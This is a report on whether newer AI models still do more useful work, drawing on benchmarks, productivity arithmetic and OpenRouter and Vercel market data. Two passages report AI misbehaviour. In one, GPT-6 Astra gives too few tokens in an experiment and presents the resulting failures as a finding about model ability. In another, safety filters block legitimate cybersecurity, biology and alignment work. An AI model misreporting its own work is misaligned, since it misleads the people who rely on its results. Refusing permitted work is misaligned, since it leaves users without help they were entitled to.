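FrontierCode 2.0 is too new to show much of a trend. On version 1.1, OpenAI's score rose from 47.5 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 53.3 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, while Grok 4.7 scored slightly lower than Grok 4.6.

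### Why nearly finished work may be worth little

Most of these tests show models improving but still falling short. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, with roughly the context a new employee would get. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every result.

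The missing 35 per cent may also be the harder part. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. A reader who didn't check the settings would have been worse off than with no experiment. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the next generation of models did not meet the standard for employees either.

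The gap between partial and complete success is even larger on long projects. The AA-Briefcase benchmark tests models on knowledge work that would take weeks, with the information scattered across thousands of emails, messages and transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the top model, Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3 per cent of the tasks.

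On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate a time horizon. Current models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they may finish a coding job in minutes that takes a person hours.

These tests don't cover everything a job involves. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models that do better on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to be more useful in practice. But they note that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, whereas employees often have to work out what the task is.

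### Everyday requests

The tests that show the most progress are mostly ones designed to be hard. Kan and colleagues chose the 206 tasks of their GDPx benchmark from fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, where they expect frontier models to matter most. The best score was 12 per cent when they released the benchmark on 1 November 2026 and 19.3 per cent by 26 November, after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. This is good evidence that stronger models still do more on the most demanding tasks. Progress could still have levelled off for most requests, and Kan and colleagues think many tasks aren't worth the cost of the most expensive model.

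A direct test of everyday use would take a random sample of ordinary requests and compare older and newer models' answers blind. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work from people experienced in those jobs. They found mainly gradual improvement on most kinds of task (rising tides), rather than sudden jumps on a few (crashing waves).

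This is the best evidence here against a plateau in ordinary office work, because the improvement was broad rather than confined to the hardest problems. But the study does not establish how to weight the tasks, because a catalogue of occupations lists what people are paid to do, which may differ a great deal from what they type into a chatbot.

Experienced users report something like a plateau. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, writes that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than its Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks. This is one person's impression of two models released about two months apart. It suggests that the best model on the market is often unnecessary, but both models could still be better than those of 2024.

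Some uses are close to their limit. Epoch AI found that American adults could pick out images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71 per cent of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so future models can hardly improve on this measure. They could still get better at following instructions, which customers may care about more.

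Test designers may also drop a task once a model masters it. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making exercise from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The test was meant to find this kind of useful progress, but its score no longer includes it. Benchmarks that designers keep making harder can therefore make AI look as if it always falls short, just as saturated benchmarks make it look as if it has stopped improving.

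### Earnings and productivity

If newer models do more useful work, companies should eventually earn more or produce more per hour. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. This may be because the models are less useful than they look, but economic gains would probably be slow even if the models were improving quickly.

Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, and checking an AI's attempt takes one. If the person has to start again whenever the attempt is unacceptable, the expected time is

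1 + 10 × (1 − p) hours

where p is the chance of an acceptable result. At 2.5 per cent, the best rate when the Remote Labor Index came out, using AI would take 10.75 hours and waste time. At Fable 5's rate of 15.8 per cent it would take about 9.4 hours, a saving of 6 per cent. The model has become six times as likely to succeed, and the company has barely noticed. At 50 per cent, the task would take six hours. People can do better than this by choosing tasks that suit the model and by reusing parts of a failed attempt, but the general pattern should hold. Most of the economic benefit comes after the model has become fairly reliable.

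Companies also need time to change how they work. Hong and colleagues gave each model its own workspace and a Google account. A better model may change little for a business until the business has arranged the same things securely, decided who checks the output, and settled who is responsible for mistakes.

Surveys that ask companies whether AI has raised their earnings are a weak test of whether newer models do more useful work. If every firm in an industry uses the same model to cut its costs, competition may pass most of the saving on to customers, leaving profits flat even though the model is doing useful work. The answers also describe a past year, when the company may have been using models that are now two generations old.

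National productivity figures are even less suited to the question. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, American firms expected to spend about $700 more per employee on AI in 2026 than in 2025. A $30 trillion economy with about 160 million workers produces nearly $190,000 per worker. Even if the extra spending generated twice its cost in output, productivity would rise by less than 0.8 per cent. US productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons, such as a recession or a wave of investment. So productivity could stay flat even if AI produced a real gain, or grow quickly for reasons that have little to do with AI.

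The firms and teams that use AI most can help show whether slow adoption or weak models are limiting the gains. If adoption is the problem, these users should already be gaining, and gaining more with each new model. If the models have stopped getting more useful, even these users should see little benefit from an upgrade. The cleanest test is to assign people at random to an old or a new model, as METR did in its pilot on speeding up a training program. The same design could be used for bookkeeping or customer service.

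### Models that public tests miss

Public evidence also lags behind what developers have built. Fable 5 has the best result on the Remote Labor Index, but Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, and access can end abruptly. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had judged only 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 scored 16.1 per cent on those projects, and would have scored 14.6 per cent on all 240 if it had failed the rest.

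Current models may be able to do more than the public can see. Kan and colleagues found that safety filters lowered the GDPx scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra by sometimes blocking work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. They argue that it is defensible either to count blocked answers as failures or not to. A blocked answer is useless to the customer, but it is weak evidence of the model's ability.

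Developers also keep finished models private for months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. If public models stopped improving for half a year, progress might have stopped, or companies might only be holding back their best models. The difference hardly matters to someone choosing a model to use now, since they can't use an unreleased one. It matters much more to an investor, who is paying for future models.

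## Whether users still pay for the strongest model

Blind comparisons of old and new models are slow and expensive, but customers roughly compare models whenever they choose one. If stronger models added nothing for most uses, customers would stop paying extra for them and eventually stop switching to them. Services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to many models, publish figures on these choices.

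### What a purchase reveals

A buyer gains from giving a task to the stronger of two models if

(p₂ − p₁) × V > c₂ − c₁

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the weaker and the stronger model produce an acceptable result, V is the value of that result, and c₁ and c₂ are the models' costs per attempt. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents with the weaker model and $1 with the stronger one, which is two percentage points more likely to succeed. The extra 90 cents is worth paying only if an acceptable result is worth more than $45. That may be true of a change to a bank's software but not of an email.

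Most buyers could choose the cheaper model even though the stronger one does better work. That choice would show that the improvement isn't worth its price to them, which is a weaker claim than saying that models have reached a practical plateau.

Four figures help to describe what buyers do. A developer's share of tokens measures how much text its models process, and its share of spending measures how much customers pay for that. The price premium compares the two. A developer with a share t of tokens and a share s of spending charges, on average,

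(s / t) / ((1 − s) / (1 − t))

times as much per token as all the others together. The fourth figure is how quickly buyers move to a new model after its release.

### Christensen's theory of overshooting

In Christensen's account, market leaders keep adding power and features for their most demanding and profitable customers, until the product does more than ordinary customers can use. A simpler, cheaper product then finds buyers, although the leaders dismiss it as inferior. It improves until it is good enough for the mainstream, and companies start to compete on cost, speed and convenience. Selland, writing for the Christensen Institute, suspects that AI may be following this pattern.

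According to the theory, the leader loses cheap, high-volume work but keeps the customers who pay most, so its sales can look healthy for years. Heavy spending on the best models therefore does not rule out overshooting. Stronger evidence of overshooting would be cheap models starting to win the demanding work as well.

Selland tests the idea with his overshoot index, which tracks the daily use of each model on OpenRouter. By late October 2026 it covered more than 190 trillion tokens a week. In his September analysis, Selland sorted models by price and measured the share of traffic in each price band. The shares depend on whether models are sorted by the price of input tokens, the text a model reads, or output tokens, the text it writes. By input price, 80 per cent of traffic went to models below $1 per million tokens and 3.3 per cent to models at $5 or more. By output price, those shares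 were 57 and 10.5 per cent. There was also an upper limit to what people would pay, since models with input prices around $150 per million tokens had almost no users.

Over five weeks, the volume going to models priced at $5 or more rose by 2 per cent, if one model's price cut is ignored, while the whole market grew 68 per cent. Without that adjustment, volume in the top band fell 34 per cent, because a company cut the model's price from $5 to $2.50 and then to $2, which moved 1.64 trillion tokens a week into a lower band. Several expensive models also appeared to lose all their users because OpenRouter names only the 50 most-used models and adds up the rest. Their customers had probably just upgraded, since four models that dropped off the list had carried 1.07 trillion tokens a week and their successors arrived with 1.09 trillion.

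Selland concludes that buyers are leaving the middle of the price range rather than the top. But his figures imply that the top band's share fell from 6.1 per cent to about 3.7 per cent even at constant prices. Use of expensive models did not fall, but almost all of the market's growth went to cheaper ones.

### Volume and money

The web-hosting company Vercel runs a similar service, AI Gateway, and publishes shares of both tokens and spending. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 36 per cent of its tokens in July 2026 but 8.6 per cent of spending, while Anthropic had 30 per cent of tokens and 65 per cent of spending. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that in August 2026 open-weight models reached 56 per cent of tokens and 14 per cent of estimated spending. The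 last column of the table gives the price premium calculated with the formula.

| Month (2026) | Service | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average price of other models, relative to open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Vercel | 11% | Under 4% | At least 3× |
| June | Vercel | 29% | Under 4% | At least 10× |
| July | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% | 6× |
| August | Vercel | 56% | 14% | 8× |
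| Late November | OpenRouter | 78% | Just over 25% | About 10× |

The open-weight share of Vercel's tokens had passed 70 per cent by the time heise online (2026) reported on it in October.

Closed models' weekly volume on OpenRouter grew about fifteenfold between the first week of December 2025 and the last full week of November 2026, from 3.7 trillion tokens to 55 trillion. Their share still fell from 69 to 22 per cent, because the total for all models grew faster, from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion. The falling share therefore does not mean that customers left.

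A developer's price premium can rise even when its own prices barely change. Anthropic's tokens cost 3.4 times as much as everyone else's in June and 4.4 times as much in July, and Vercel attributes part of the rise to the return of Anthropic's expensive Fable 5. But the average price on the gateway fell by 13.6 per cent in July, which, combined with the June shares in Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), implies that Anthropic's own average price hardly changed. The premium grew mainly because other developers' customers moved to cheaper models. At OpenAI, for instance, 85 per cent of the added volume went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model of its generation.

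The growth of open-weight spending in July came almost entirely from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. In Christensen's terms, the cheap entrants were moving upmarket. The two models' success also shows that customers of open-weight models will pay much more for a stronger one.

### The strongest model and the best-selling one

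Anthropic received a large share of spending on Vercel's gateway in July, but only about a fifth of that went to its strongest model, Fable 5. Fable 5 received 13.2 per cent of all spending on the gateway, less than the older and cheaper Opus 4.8.

Company bills show a similar pattern. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) cites Ramp figures in which Fable 5 made up about 6 per cent of Anthropic's tokens and 11 per cent of its revenue a month after launch. Willison (2026) quotes Ramp's July breakdown, based on billing data from 70,000 companies, which puts Opus 4.8 at 28 per cent and Fable 5 at 8 per cent. The ten Anthropic models listed total only 63 per cent, so the percentages may be shares of spending on all developers' models. If so, Fable 5 had about an eighth of Anthropic's total, close to Tunguz's 11 per cent.

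Tunguz argues that new releases matter less and less to buyers. Major developers released about two models every three days, but 84 per cent of the OpenRouter tokens he could trace went to models scoring more than 10 per cent below the best available. In one week in August, six models accounted for 80 per cent of the volume. Weighted by use, they scored about 77 per cent as high as the best model and cost a fortieth as much as Fable 5. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* made a similar claim in October.

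However, most use was already far from the frontier before release fatigue could have caused it. In the 2025 data that Demirer and colleagues studied, at least 90 per cent of tokens came from models whose measured intelligence was well below that of the best one (summarised in whoisnnamdi (2026), *Tokens Aren't Fungible*). In Tunguz's own series, the share near the frontier fell only slightly, from 17.5 per cent in the 13 weeks from November 2025 to 14.6 per cent in the spring. His measure can also fall without any customer changing model, when a large advance by one developer leaves all the others more than 10 per cent behind.

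A model with 77 per cent of another's score does not necessarily do 77 per cent of the work. Tunguz calculates in *There’s not enough AI* that premium models cost 13 times as much as the cheapest tier and score a fifth higher on measured intelligence. That higher score could bring no improvement on one task but turn failure into success on another. The buyer's decision depends on how much the premium model improves the result on the task at hand and on how much the task is worth.

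### How quickly buyers switch

Buyers are still switching models. In July, 81 per cent of tokens on Vercel's gateway went to models that had not been there six months earlier. By November, Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that a model's half-life was six weeks and that most traffic went to models less than two months old. If a model's traffic halves every six weeks, about 5 per cent of it remains after six months.

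This is evidence that buyers still care about new models, but they may choose a new model because it is stronger or because it is cheaper. DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens rose from under 1 per cent in April to 17 per cent in May, while its share of spending stayed near 1 per cent (Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026)). The average price fell by 13.6 per cent from June to July. Vercel calculates that it would have stayed about the same if customers had kept their June mix of models, so the whole fall came from customers choosing cheaper ones.

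Three in five teams with substantial traffic changed at least a quarter of their model mix in July. A quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30 per cent, while another quarter paid at least 20 per cent more. Most of the teams that cut costs had been paying more than the average, and most of those whose costs rose had been paying less. Buyers may have been matching models to tasks more carefully, but chance variation would produce the same pattern, since a team with an unusually expensive month is likely to have a cheaper one next.

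Vercel's ranking also changes when it counts teams instead of tokens. In mid-November, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, was still the main model for 3.7 per cent of teams, almost as many as Anthropic's new Opus 5.5 (3.8 per cent). Fable 5, its successors and GPT-6 Astra were all absent from the ten models with the most teams (Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026)). Heavy users seem to switch models quickly, while many small users don't change an application that already works.

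Customers who stay with one model may be satisfied rather than indifferent. Aubakirova and colleagues compared this to Cinderella's slipper, because customers try each new model on problems that earlier ones could not solve, and those who find one that works build their systems around it. Just over half of the OpenRouter users in Demirer and colleagues' study used only one model. Loyalty looks weaker in Vercel's 2026 data, but the two services have different customers, and Vercel's figures measure tokens rather than users.

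A cheap model can also gain usage without taking customers from competitors. xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1 at heavily subsidised prices, sometimes free, and whoisnnamdi notes that this had no effect on demand for other models. Some of the growth in cheap token use therefore comes from work that nobody would have paid to run on a frontier model.

### Biases in the data

OpenRouter tends to attract developers who want the cheapest useful model, while large companies often prefer to control who can use which model with software inside their own systems (Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three*). Tunguz acknowledges that OpenRouter's rankings exclude traffic sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Both points suggest that the rankings understate the use of expensive models.

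The bias towards price-sensitive customers on Vercel's gateway does not seem to explain Fable 5's modest sales, though. Fable 5 made up roughly 11 to 13 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in Ramp's company bills, compared with 20 per cent on the gateway. If the bias were the reason, the share in Ramp's data should have been the larger of the two.

Enterprise customers have been slower to adopt open-weight models than the token counts suggest. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran one in production in June, when such models handled 29 per cent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway. A few heavy users can evidently raise that share considerably.

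Agents distort token counts even more. By November, they accounted for 79 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but only 54 per cent of spending and 21 per cent of requests. At each step an agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model, so the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Most of this is text the model has recently processed, and providers charge little to read it again from a cache. On average, an output token on OpenRouter costs 28 times as much as a cached input token. In a request with 85,000 cached tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the output makes up 1.2 per cent of the tokens but a quarter of the cost.

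Vercel's spending estimates value every request at the developer's list price, so they ignore discounts and free offers. If large customers negotiate lower prices for expensive models, they spend less on those models than the estimates show. Some of the premium also pays for things other than capability. In 2025, open models were about 90 per cent cheaper than closed ones with the same measured intelligence but had less than 30 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may have missed real differences, or that buyers worried about privacy, support and the developer's reputation.

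Cheap models may also cause losses that neither figure includes. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) argues that buyers follow price rather than quality, but warns that the data cannot distinguish an efficient choice from a cheap one that leaves someone else to deal with the errors. If a user loses an hour to an agent's mistake, the saving on tokens was probably not worth it.

### Good enough, or not yet

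One view is that many tasks already show diminishing returns from stronger models, so most buyers have little reason to pay for the next one. Tunguz thinks performance is "already good enough at a meaningful discount" for most uses, with exceptions such as software architecture and security design. He predicts that each new leading model will win less of the market than the one before. If he is right, developers will find it increasingly hard to earn back the cost of a large training run.

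The opposing view is that people have wrongly called models good enough since GPT-4 because they judged them by what customers were asking for at the time. In 2023 hardly anyone asked a model to work unsupervised through hundreds of steps, because it would have failed. Agents sent 19 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, and their share rose to 79 per cent in less than a year. A survey of satisfied chatbot users in 2023 would have missed most of this demand.

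The growth of agents supports both views to some extent. OpenRouter reports that in January and February 2026 only a few developers had models capable of advanced autonomous work. Open-weight models then became good enough to do it, and tokens used by agents now cost 12 cents per million, down from 41 cents in early November and less than people pay. Stronger models created the market, but cheaper ones took most of the volume within months. A frontier developer in this position needs to keep finding new kinds of work, because it cannot rely for long on the last kind it made possible.

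The next few releases should help decide between the two views. The July figures on Vercel's gateway give a starting point for three of the comparisons in the table, and OpenRouter's recent figures give one for the fourth.

| What to watch | Starting point | If most buyers have enough | If strength still sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending a new top model wins in its first full month | 13.2% for Fable 5 | Falls with each release | Holds steady or rises |
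| Spending on closed models | Up about 30% in July | Stops growing while total use grows | Keeps growing |
| Choice between an old model and a better, dearer one from the same developer | Opus 4.8 outsold Fable 5 | Customers stay with the old one | Customers move up within a few months |
| Total spending compared with tokens | Spending has lagged since early October | Spending falls as prices fall | Spending catches up as new uses appear |

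The slowdown in spending on OpenRouter since October gives some early support to the first view. OpenRouter suggests that customers may have begun to manage their costs more urgently. But leading developers had also just cut their prices, so customers could have spent less per token without choosing weaker models. These comparisons need to hold each model's price constant, as Selland's mistake with the top price band shows.

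If closed developers lose sales, it will also matter which models customers switch to. In July, Anthropic received more than 80 per cent of the money spent on coding agents through Vercel, while DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens. If coding customers moved their spending from Anthropic to the cheapest models, that would suggest they no longer needed more capability. If they moved it to expensive open-weight models like Kimi K3, Anthropic's investors would be no better off, but customers would still be paying for stronger models. Databricks now publishes token and spending shares for thousands of enterprises, which should show whether large companies follow the same pattern.
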